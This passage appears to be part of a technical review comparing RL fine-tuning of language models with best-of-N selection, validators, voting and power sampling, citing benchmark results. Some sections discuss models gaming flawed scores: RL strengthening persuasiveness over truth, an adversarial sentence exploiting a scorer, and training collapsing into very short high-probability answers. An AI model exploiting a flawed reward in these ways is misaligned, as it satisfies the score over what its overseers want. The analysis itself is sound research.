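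Learning across prompts also affects which answers RL can reach. Suppose the base model gives a correct answer once in a million attempts. Best-of-N with a perfect validator needs almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of finding it. Ideal RL with β = 0.05 would give this answer 99.8% of the time. But a training run that draws ten attempts per visit to the prompt would almost never see the answer, so it could rarely reward that answer directly.

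RL might still indirectly teach a model to produce solutions that the base model almost never samples. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each step right 20% of the time, independently of the others. The whole solution then succeeds about once in ten million attempts. If RL on easier prompts raises each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time, even though training never rewarded it. Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University argue that RL discovers new behaviour in roughly this way when it trains a model to chain skills such as solving a subproblem, checking a step and revising a plan.

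Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful. In *The Invisible Leash?*, they examine how RL may stay confined to solutions the base model already produces. The formula alone can't settle this, because a language model gives nearly every text some probability above zero. The answer depends on whether training ever reaches the unlikely texts.

Real optimisers also fall short of the ideal solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO, a common RL algorithm, as only approximately maximising the KL-penalised objective. Suppose two correct answers start at 20% and 10%. The ideal solution keeps the first twice as likely as the second. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a forum post, a simplified form of RL training gives the likelier answer the larger update at each step, so its lead grows until it dominates. This would make answers less varied than the theory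 predicts. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites evidence that gains in pass@1 typically come with less variety and lower pass@k.

### Verification compared with copying

Setlur and colleagues group RL and best-of-N together as methods that use scores, and ask whether a model should learn from scores or simply copy good solutions. The copying method trains on n correct solutions from an expert policy fairly close to the base model. The scoring method gets n solutions from the base model itself, each with a score. A solution earns nothing until it reaches the correct answer, and then one point for each token left in a budget of H tokens, so solutions that reach the answer sooner score higher.

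Copying an expert can provably fall short of the expert by order H/√n, where H is the token budget and n is the amount of data. Training a validator on the scores, and then training the policy against that validator, falls short by at most order H/n. If the data grows in proportion to the token budget, the validator method's shortfall stays level while the copying method's grows with √H, so quadrupling both the data and the budget would double the shortfall from copying.

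The proof requires that the base model's solutions vary widely in how quickly they succeed, and that there is a reasonable chance of drawing one that scores clearly above average. This variety makes copying harder, because the model has to imitate slow solutions as well as quick ones, without scores to distinguish them. When scores are available, the variety helps because it provides better solutions to reinforce.

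In a small test, GPT-2 XL had to write a sequence containing a hidden pattern of five tokens. RL almost matched the expert until the token budget became very large, while copying fell further behind. When the researchers made the base model's solutions less varied, copying did better, mainly because the validator was less accurate. On mathematics problems, the scoring method was best-of-N with a trained validator, which beat copying with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and also beat S1, a published model trained on copied reasoning.

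This is good evidence for using feedback, under the stated conditions. It can't show whether RL is better than best-of-N, because the theorem is about training against a validator and the mathematics results are about selection. Setlur and colleagues connect the two by describing best-of-N as a stand-in for the first few rounds of RL. Their copying method also relied on checking, because in the small test they sampled from the base model until a correct solution appeared and used that as the example to copy.

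### Why train through a validator?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzle. Developers often collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model on them, and run RL against it. The reward model can't hold any information about people's preferences that wasn't in the data, and new answers written by the policy don't add any, since people don't judge them. Training the policy directly on the preferences should therefore work just as well.

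Both routes provably lead to the same policy in an idealised case, where reward models and policies can express exactly the same scoring functions and optimisation is perfect. A policy can act as a scorer because the log-probability it assigns to an answer can serve as a score.

In practice, RL-style training did better. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this on summaries of forum posts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy to prefer one of two answers. Offline DPO used the original human preferences. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became the training pair. GPT-4o compared the summaries from both versions with summaries written by people.

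| Policy | Win rate, 1.4-billion-parameter model (%) | Win rate, 2.8-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO from the same start | 56.1 | 60.8 |

Both versions used the same human data and number of training steps. A second pass over the data raised the smaller offline model only to 52.2%.

Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between checking and generating answers. On many problems, a rule that recognises a good answer is much simpler than a procedure that writes one, so a model can learn the rule from less data. RL then has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule. They found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they examined, such as the KL penalty working better, but they don't claim to have proved it. Setlur and colleagues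 reach their result without assuming that checking is easier.

If Swamy and colleagues are right, much of the advantage comes from the reward model, and best-of-N can use the same reward model without training the policy. Their online method already depends on selection, since each training pair is the best and worst of 25 samples. The puzzle also disappears when the reward comes from unit tests or an answer key, because each check of a new answer adds information that no earlier dataset contained.

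### Does filtering preserve qualities that RL destroys?

A validator's score often only approximates what people want, and picking the best of N samples might handle that gap differently from RL. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022) that RL from human feedback seemed no worse than alternatives such as filtering. In the comments, davidad objected that human raters favour answers that look well reasoned. In ordinary text, he argued, looking well reasoned correlates with being right, and the base model has learned this correlation. He argued that RL would break it by strengthening whatever makes answers look well reasoned, while filtering would preserve it by choosing among answers the base model wrote.

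Shlegeris tentatively replied that RL with a KL penalty only reweights the base model's answers by their scores. This matches the formulas, in which neither this kind of RL nor picking the best of N samples changes the proportions among answers with the same score. At any given score, the share of answers that are right is therefore the same as in the base model. In the ideal case, the two methods can differ only in how much probability they give to each score.

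Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, offered a counterexample in which a model blends the outputs of three parts. One part contributes to both truth and persuasiveness, one to truth alone and one to persuasiveness alone. Training can change only the weights in the blend. The weights start equal, and the parts' outputs average 1, 1 and 2 on their own scales, each with a standard deviation of 1. Filtering for a persuasiveness of 2, which roughly one answer in 60 reaches, raises the average truth score from 0.67 to about 1.17. RL reaches the same persuasiveness by putting all the weight on the third part, which lowers the truth score to 0.

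Paul Christiano pointed out that this model cannot produce the distribution that filtering gives, whatever blend it uses. He argued that, with a KL penalty, the mismatch can arise only when the model is limited in this way. Marks had already noted the limit, and he gave the example little weight as an account of what happens in practice, partly because best-of-N also over-optimises flawed scores.

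Erik Jenner gave a simpler version of davidad's worry. If a score is positively correlated with true quality, the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples will tend to be high quality too. But a change to the model's parameters could raise the average score just as much without changing quality.

The KL penalty discourages that change. Suppose score and quality each follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 1,000 samples has an average score of 3.24 and an average quality of 1.62. Raising the score alone by 3.24 requires a KL divergence of 7.0 nats. The ideal RL solution raises the score by 3.24 and quality by 1.62, as filtering does, and requires only 5.3 nats. In this example, quality fails to rise with the score only if RL has a weak penalty or misses the ideal solution. Jenner himself wrote that he was unsure what kinds of parameter changes RL from human feedback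 makes.

LawrenceC described a case where even ideal RL does worse than best-of-N. A million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the scorer wrongly gives one adversarial sentence a score of 100,000. Best-of-100 returns that sentence about once in 10,000 uses. RL gives it at least half of the probability unless β is above roughly 7,200. At that setting, an ordinary sentence with a score of 100 becomes only 1.4% more likely relative to one with a score of 0, so RL has almost no useful effect. Capping the scores at 100 would solve the problem, but only if the developer knows where to put the cap.

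## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning is already in the base model?

In theory, RL with a KL penalty only reweights answers that the base model can already give, but real training runs could do more or less than that. Researchers have tested this by letting the base model answer each question many times and comparing its answers with the RL-trained model's. The result depends on how the base model's answers are selected. Without a validator, a system can use only the answers and the probabilities that the model gave them. One answer from an RL-trained model is usually better than an answer selected this way, but worse than one selected by a perfect validator.

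### Up to 1,024 attempts with a perfect validator

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared public models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were mostly Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but also included Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Developers had applied RL to them straight after pretraining and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues used the same prompts and sampling settings for each model before and after RL, and drew 1,024 answers per question on the AIME and AMC competitions and 128 on most other sets.

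With a single attempt, the RL-trained models were ahead, in some cases by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. But the base models' pass@k rose faster, and they overtook the RL models after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

The two models could also solve mostly the same problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

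The second half of that conclusion is less secure, even on their own data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, without a KL penalty. They then tested the models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems from MATH. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
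|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

In the comparison of the six algorithms, every RL model scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. On Omni-MATH, three were ahead by less than a point and three were behind by up to 2.1 points. RL raised single-answer accuracy on Omni-MATH by 14 to 18 points but hardly changed what the model could solve in 256 attempts. A clear loss appeared only when GRPO training continued to 450 steps.

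These runs also missed most of the possible improvement. The best of the six algorithms scored 28.1% on Omni-MATH with one answer per problem, which closed about 30% of the gap between the base model's pass@1 and its pass@256.

The RL model's less varied output explains part of its loss at large k. When Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Drawing 32 answers per question during training, instead of 8, also helped slightly. Adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much worse, even though the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the base model. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

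### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, and this matters more as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. Its pass@16 would be 1.6%, its pass@128 would be 12%, and its pass@1,024 would be 64%. A language model's guesses cluster on plausible numbers, so it may need fewer attempts. The base model's lead appears at large k, where guessing could inflate its score.

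Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest questions, which a model got right in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model and the RL model had each solved 25 such questions. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25, and the RL model on 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes get right without reasoning. The base model then had sound solutions for 5 of its 6 clear cases, and the RL model for 4 of its 6. Guessing didn't explain the base model's results on these questions, though the AIME sample is tiny.

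Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the usual pass@k formula but counts an answer as correct only if the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") is also correct and complete. Since people can't read all the solutions, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 checked each one several times. The researchers then read some of its verdicts on the hardest problems.

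Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the RL model. Under CoT-Pass@K, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised its solutions. On MATH500 and AMC the difference was small, because the base model solved those problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva the RL model showed no improvement, which they attribute to its training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

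Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct final answers can improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a question are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the unsound ones reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. After GRPO's scaling, a sound solution scores +1.0 on average and an unsound one −0.43, so training makes sound solutions more likely. They prove that this holds on the training questions if the groups of sampled solutions are large and sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to give the right answer. An unsound solution that reaches the right answer still gets the full reward. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still contained flawed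 reasoning.

This is good evidence that raw pass@k overstates base models' ability on AIME, but it covers one pair of models and depends on an automatic judge. The judge learned from an RL-trained reasoning model, so it may overrate solutions in a similar style. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues found no such advantage for RL, but they used smaller models and far fewer problems.

Programming offers a cleaner test because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. In Yue and colleagues' study, the base models overtook the RL models on programming too. But Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, another RL-trained model, which showed significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024 and a lasting lead on a newer edition of LiveCodeBench. So lucky guesses can't explain the whole disagreement.

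### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, offers a different explanation. As Wen and colleagues summarise it, earlier runs may have stuck to a single domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model began to explore. ProRL reports new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also some loss in pass@k.

More training steps alone don't seem to be enough. In the table above, tripling the length of GRPO training cut pass@256 on new Omni-MATH problems by 4.4 points. That run used one kind of problem and was still fairly short, so it doesn't test the claim that long training on varied tasks helps.

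Newer results suggest that the difficulty of the problems matters. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained three small models with a reward for correct answers. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, RL raised pass@16 from 45.6% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2025 and from 21.1% to 32.2% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. For the older Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easier tests, pass@16 hardly changed, going from 87.5% to 87.9% on MATH500 and from 47.8% to 47.4% on Minerva.

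Gains of this size at 16 attempts are hard to reconcile with the idea that RL only makes existing solutions more frequent while narrowing the range of problems the model can solve. They don't refute it, because many base models in the earlier study needed more than 16 attempts to catch up with their RL-trained versions. Each competition also has only 30 problems. Training capped answers at 4,096 tokens, which is short for problems this hard, so RL may partly have taught the model to finish within the limit. Outside language, Bhatnagar's image study found some prompts that only the RL-trained model could solve.

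### Majority voting

The simplest method without a validator is a majority vote on the final answer. With enough attempts, it settles on whichever answer has the highest total probability under the model.

Voting therefore magnifies a lead, whether the leading answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. A vote among five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote among fifteen is right 79% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the vote is right only 32% and 21% of the time. The right answer can also win with much less than half the votes when the wrong answers differ from each other. With 30% of the votes, it still wins if no single wrong answer gets more than 25%.

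Mittal and colleagues report enough results to compare the two extremes with RL. In the table below, the base model makes the same number of attempts in the second and last columns, and the RL model gives one answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | One base answer | Majority of 16 | One RL answer | Perfect validator, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 87.5 |
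| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 23.0 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 51.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Minerva | 10.8 | 14.3 | 19.2 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 37.8 | 40.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 16.6 | 21.1 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, a plain vote achieved 93% of RL's gain on MATH500 and all of it on Minerva, without any feedback. For Qwen3-4B, it achieved 73% on AIME 2024 but only 39% on HMMT, the hardest of the tests. Voting works only when the right answer is the model's most common one, which it often isn't on hard problems.

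In every row, a perfect validator choosing from 16 base-model attempts would have beaten one RL answer, so a good enough validator might too. But differences of two or three points on the competition sets mean little. The RL figures also come from the end of training. An earlier checkpoint scored 29.0% on AIME 2025, which would put RL below the vote.

### Power sampling

Power sampling also works without a validator, but it looks at the probability of a whole written solution and ignores which solutions agree. It raises each solution's probability to a power α greater than 1 and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1 again:

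new probability = (base probability)^α / sum of (base probability)^α over all solutions

This makes likely solutions more likely and unlikely ones less likely, which researchers call sharpening. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect, but it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, without accounting for the tokens that could follow. For example, a question might have three possible solutions, X, Y and Z. X starts with one method, while Y and Z both start with another and reach the same answer as each other.

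| Solution | Final answer | Base model (%) | Temperature 1/4 (%) | Power sampling, α = 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 45 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Y | 15 | 35 | 62.4 | 26.0 |
| Z | 15 | 20 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

Power sampling favours X because it is the most likely single solution. Low-temperature sampling chooses the method first, so X loses ground because its method starts with 45% of the probability, against 55% for the method that Y and Z share. A majority vote among many attempts would return 15, which has 55% of the probability. The table doesn't show whether 12 or 15 is correct, and all three techniques rely on the model's probabilities being a fair guide to that.

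A real question has too many possible solutions to add up all their probabilities. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) therefore uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens. The system then picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on. The system raises the base model's probability for each version to the power α, divides the new version's result by the old one's, and corrects this ratio for how likely the model is to propose each version. If the ratio is at least 1, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise, it does so with a probability equal to the ratio. After ten such rounds, the model adds the next block. For a typical MATH500 answer, the procedure generates 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

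Karan and Du set α to 4 and compared the results with those from GRPO, trained on the MATH training problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that this training did not cover. The figures are percentages of problems solved with one final answer.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
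| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved about 86% of RL's gain with each of the two Qwen models. It did better than RL on programming, where the RL model relied on transfer from its training in mathematics. Its pass@k also stayed high, while the RL model's levelled off.

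The Phi results are a poor measure of RL, because that training run barely improved mathematics and made programming worse. Lowering the temperature takes no extra compute, yet in the low-temperature column it gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B two thirds of RL's gain on MATH500. Researchers who sample the base model at full temperature can therefore credit RL with an improvement that they could have got by lowering the temperature. Karan and Du did not compare power sampling with a majority vote, which could have used about nine ordinary answers for the same number of tokens.

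### How power sampling has held up

Mittal and colleagues got similar results with power sampling on their 3-billion-parameter models. With Qwen2.5-3B, power sampling scored 65.8% on MATH500, compared with 66.9% for RL, and 30.7% on Minerva, compared with 27.2% for RL. With Llama, it scored five points lower than RL on MATH500 and matched it on Minerva.

With Qwen3-4B, power sampling scored lower than ordinary sampling on all three of the harder competition tests. On AIME 2024 it scored 27.6%, compared with 29.5% for one ordinary answer and 40.9% for RL. But the comparison may underestimate power sampling, because something in the implementation or its settings apparently reduces accuracy. At α = 1, power sampling should reproduce the base model, yet it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024 and lost about 11 points on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B.

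Mittal and colleagues' main experiment avoids the sampler. They ran the same RL training loop twice, rewarding correct answers in one run and high probability under the base model in the other. With the probability reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 58.3% to 63.5% at its best checkpoint, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training, although its reward kept rising. Each extra token lowers the probability of a text, so the most probable answers are very short, and the model learned to write those. When they treated all answers as having the same number of tokens, training was stable and accuracy ended at 60.0%.

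Milder sharpening did better. Training Qwen3-4B towards the power distribution with α = 1.25, without rewarding correctness, raised accuracy on HMMT from 9.4% to 15.3%, close to the 16.6% of ordinary RL. It gave about half of RL's gain on AIME 2024 and very little on AIME 2025. It also raised pass@16 on all three tests. Rewarding correct answers was still better on each test with a single answer, and it was the only approach that stayed reliable across models and settings. Part of RL's gain on hard problems is therefore sharpening, but the share varies a lot from test to test.

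In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) examine whether the samplers produce the power distribution. They find that Karan and Du's method accepts a rewrite almost entirely according to whether it is more probable, and then gets stuck. A faster alternative, Power-SMC, grows many partial answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. In their test with 64 partial answers, the weight was concentrated on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and by the end all the surviving answers came from six beginnings.

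If these methods mostly just search for probable text, a simpler search should do as well. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-N with the model's own average log-probability per token as the score. In a second version, the model wrote 16 answers in parallel, and every 64 tokens the system kept the four most probable and copied them. They also trained models towards the power distribution directly. These are the results on MATH500, in percent:

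| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N by own probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| The same, with copying every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Training towards the power distribution | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The version with copying came within a point of Power-SMC on all three models. Training towards the true power distribution was the best method for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raising its GPQA score from 35.1% at low temperature to 41.0%. It did little for Phi, and it failed on Qwen2.5-7B because the answers became too short, a problem Mittal and colleagues also had. The inference-time samplers seem to avoid this problem only because they never get close to their target distribution.

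Apart from that one result, no method gained more than about one point over low-temperature sampling on GPQA, and some lost accuracy. The gains from sharpening therefore depend on the model and the task. Talwar and colleagues did not include a model trained on correct answers, so their results are relevant to why power sampling works, but the comparison with RL comes from the other two papers.

### What a validator has to beat

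A majority vote improves accuracy without a validator, so a validator's contribution is only the improvement over that vote. When Montgomery and colleagues used their small scorer to weight the votes on AIME 2025, accuracy rose by 16.9 points over a single attempt. A plain vote would have raised it by 14.7 points, so the scorer added 2.2.

Gap recovered doesn't separate the two contributions, because it starts from pass@1. In Mittal and colleagues' results, voting alone recovers 52% of the gap for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 but only 13% for Llama on Minerva. A validator that recovered 40% would be worse than useless in the first case and very helpful in the second. Starting from the vote gives a fairer figure:

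validator's share = (accuracy with the validator − majority vote) / (pass@N − majority vote)

On AIME 2024, the base model scores 37.8% by voting and 45.6% on pass@16. A validator that scored 42% would close 54% of the gap between them, while one that scored 36% would have a negative share because it would do worse than voting.

The compute budgets have to match as well. If checking an answer takes as much computation as writing one, 16 checked answers should be compared with a vote among 32 unchecked ones. Singhi and colleagues matched computation this way when they compared written checks with voting.

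When outputs have no short final answer to count, as with essays, most programs and long agent runs, the baseline can be a single answer at a well-chosen temperature or the attempt to which the model assigns the highest probability. In Talwar and colleagues' tests on MATH500, choosing by the model's own probability beat low temperature by 1.6 to 4.1 points, so a separate validator should have to beat that method too.

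## How many validated samples is one answer from an RL-trained model worth?

The base model needs the fewest validated samples to match one answer from the RL-trained model when the validator is perfect, but users rarely have a perfect validator. With a practical validator, it needs more samples and may not catch up at any number. Very few experiments have measured this on the same model, and the most careful one used images.

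### An early comparison on school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, applied both methods to the same 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind, using the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. They started from either the model prompted with only five worked examples or the model after training on the written solutions that come with the problems.

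For the validator baseline, the model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, an outcome scorer rated them, and a weighted vote chose the answer. For RL, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and then trained on those that passed a filter. One filter kept solutions with the right final answer, and another kept only the solution that the outcome scorer rated highest. This procedure, a simple form of RL known as expert iteration, ran for up to five rounds. The version with the scorer effectively trained the model to imitate its own best-of-96 solutions.

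These are the error rates on the test problems, in percent. For the single answers, the model always took the most likely next token.

| Method | Five examples in the prompt | Trained on written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One base answer | 54.3 | 41.1 |
| One answer after RL on final answers | 36.4 | 35.0 |
| One answer after RL on the scorer's choices | 31.5 | 31.2 |
| Majority of 96 base answers | 41.4 | 22.3 |
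| 96 base answers with the outcome scorer | 27.8 | 14.8 |

For the model trained on written solutions, the better RL run removed about a quarter of the errors, while the scorer removed almost two thirds. A plain vote among the 96 samples also did much better than one RL answer, so over half of the scorer's lead over RL came from having that many samples. For the model with five examples in its prompt, the vote was 10 points behind RL, and the scorer was only 3.7 points ahead of RL.

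One RL answer was therefore worth fewer than 96 validated samples from either starting point. Uesato and colleagues didn't test smaller numbers, so the true number could be anywhere below that. They also picked the best of the five RL rounds by its error on the test problems, which gives RL a slight advantage. Sampling settings mattered as much as RL did. The model with five examples had an error rate of 77.7% when it sampled one answer at full temperature and 54.3% when it took the most likely tokens.

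The scorer had two further benefits. One was sounder reasoning among solutions that reached the right answer. When human raters checked such solutions from the model trained on written solutions, they found a wrong step in 11.4% of those chosen by majority vote and 4.4% of those chosen by the outcome scorer. RL on final answers didn't reduce this problem, as the rate with majority vote was 12.1% after RL. The other benefit is that a system can withhold answers with low scores. With a step scorer, withholding the lowest-scoring 30% of answers cut the error rate from 14.1% to 2.7%.

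### Newer comparisons on language tasks

Few later experiments on language tasks compare one answer from an RL-trained model with using a practical validator on the same starting model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* comes close by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with step scorers guiding its search, to single answers from RL-trained models of about the same size. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 88.0% on MATH500 and 33.3% on AIME 2024. Four RL-trained models scored between 77.2% and 83.6% on MATH500 and between 23.3% and 33.3% on AIME.

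On MATH500, a majority vote alone brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 83.6%, level with the best of the four RL-trained models, so the validator's win is less clear than it looks. On AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, the validator matched the best RL result and beat the others by only two or three problems. The RL-trained models may also have started from different weights, so the comparison can't isolate what RL added.

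Kaushik and Goyal (2026) provide a stricter match in *Test-Time Selection and Curriculum Learning for RL Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a student report for a Stanford course. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on worked solutions to Countdown puzzles and then applied RL, which raised the accuracy of a single answer on 50 test puzzles from 31.6% to 44.0%. They also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B as a validator on 96,000 attempts labelled right or wrong. When the validator chose between two answers from the model before RL, accuracy was 48.0%, so the exchange rate was 2.

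That number is uncertain because the test had only 50 puzzles, which gives an accuracy near 50% a margin of error of about 14 points either way. When Kaushik and Goyal repeated the RL run with the same settings for another experiment, they reported a peak test accuracy of 64.1%. With the validator and 16 samples, the base model reached only 54.0%, so it would not have caught up with the repeated run. The validator also added little, since choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability worked equally well with two samples and slightly better with 16.

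The number of validated samples that one RL answer is worth also depends on how much the model has learned before RL begins. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) found that RL added at most a third of a point once a model had trained on worked answers, so one answer with RL was worth hardly more than one from the same model without it. The same feedback can also suit one use better than the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a validator that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can be a worse source of rewards for RL than a less accurate one.

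### How the image study set up its test

Bhatnagar measured how many validated samples from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, match one image from a public RL-trained version of it. The RL training used Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to models that turn noise into an image over many steps. The reward came from GenEval's detector, which checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position.

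The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's wording, but the RL model was not trained on any of them. Of these, 258 use objects that the detector can recognise, in harder combinations such as five of the same object or three objects with three colours. The other 140 name everyday objects that the detector can't recognise.

Separate models chose and graded the images. The practical validator, the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B, answered one yes-or-no question about each image. One judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model from another family, which answered separate questions about the parts of each prompt. The other judge combined the object detector OWLv2 with GenEval's rules. An image counted as correct only if both judges passed it.

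Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote a plan that specified the validator, its question, the base model's guidance scale and a sample size of 16. The single main test was whether best-of-16 with this validator is as accurate as one image from the RL-trained model. The plan is time-stamped but sits in a private repository, so it offers weaker assurance than an entry in a public registry.

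### 7.5 samples with a perfect validator

| Method | Correct images (%) |
|---|---|
| One base image | 41.2 |
| Best of 16 base images, PickScore | 46.5 |
| Best of 16 base images, InternVL3.5-8B | 58.8 |
| One RL image | 68.0 |
| Best of 16 base images, perfect validator | 75.6 |

With a perfect validator, the base model needed about 7.5 samples to match one image from the RL-trained model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). The fraction comes from interpolating between whole numbers of samples. The base model needed 6.3 samples on prompts with objects that the reward detector knows and 22.4 on the others. The larger number doesn't mean that RL helped more on those prompts, because one base image was already correct for 67.1% of them. The base model needed many samples to reach RL's 92.8% because further samples brought little improvement.

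Other models gave similar rates with a perfect validator. FLUX.1-dev, a different image generator, needed 6.4 samples to match its RL-trained version. Stable Diffusion needed 5.2 samples to match a version trained with DiffusionNFT, another RL method.

The perfect validator in this study uses the judges' verdicts, so it repeats their mistakes. According to those verdicts, eight samples from the base model should be enough to match one RL image, but when people graded the images the validator chose from eight, the base model scored 9.3 points lower.

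### The gap with a practical validator

In the planned test, best-of-16 with InternVL3.5-8B as the validator was 9.3 points behind one RL image (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Doubling the number of samples to 32 raised accuracy only from 58.8% to 60.3%, so matching one RL image would in practice take more than 32 samples, if it is possible at all. The validator recovered only about half of the gap between one base image and a perfect choice from 16, because it often chose a wrong image when a correct one was available.

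Human labellers saw a smaller gap. They didn't know which model had made each image, and they put best-of-16 behind by 5.5 points, then by 6.5 points in a repeat with newly drawn images. A validator with 38 billion parameters narrowed the gap in the repeat to 2.3 points, which could be chance. The larger validator was less than one point better than the smaller one when scored by the automatic judges and averaged over all possible sets of 16 images.

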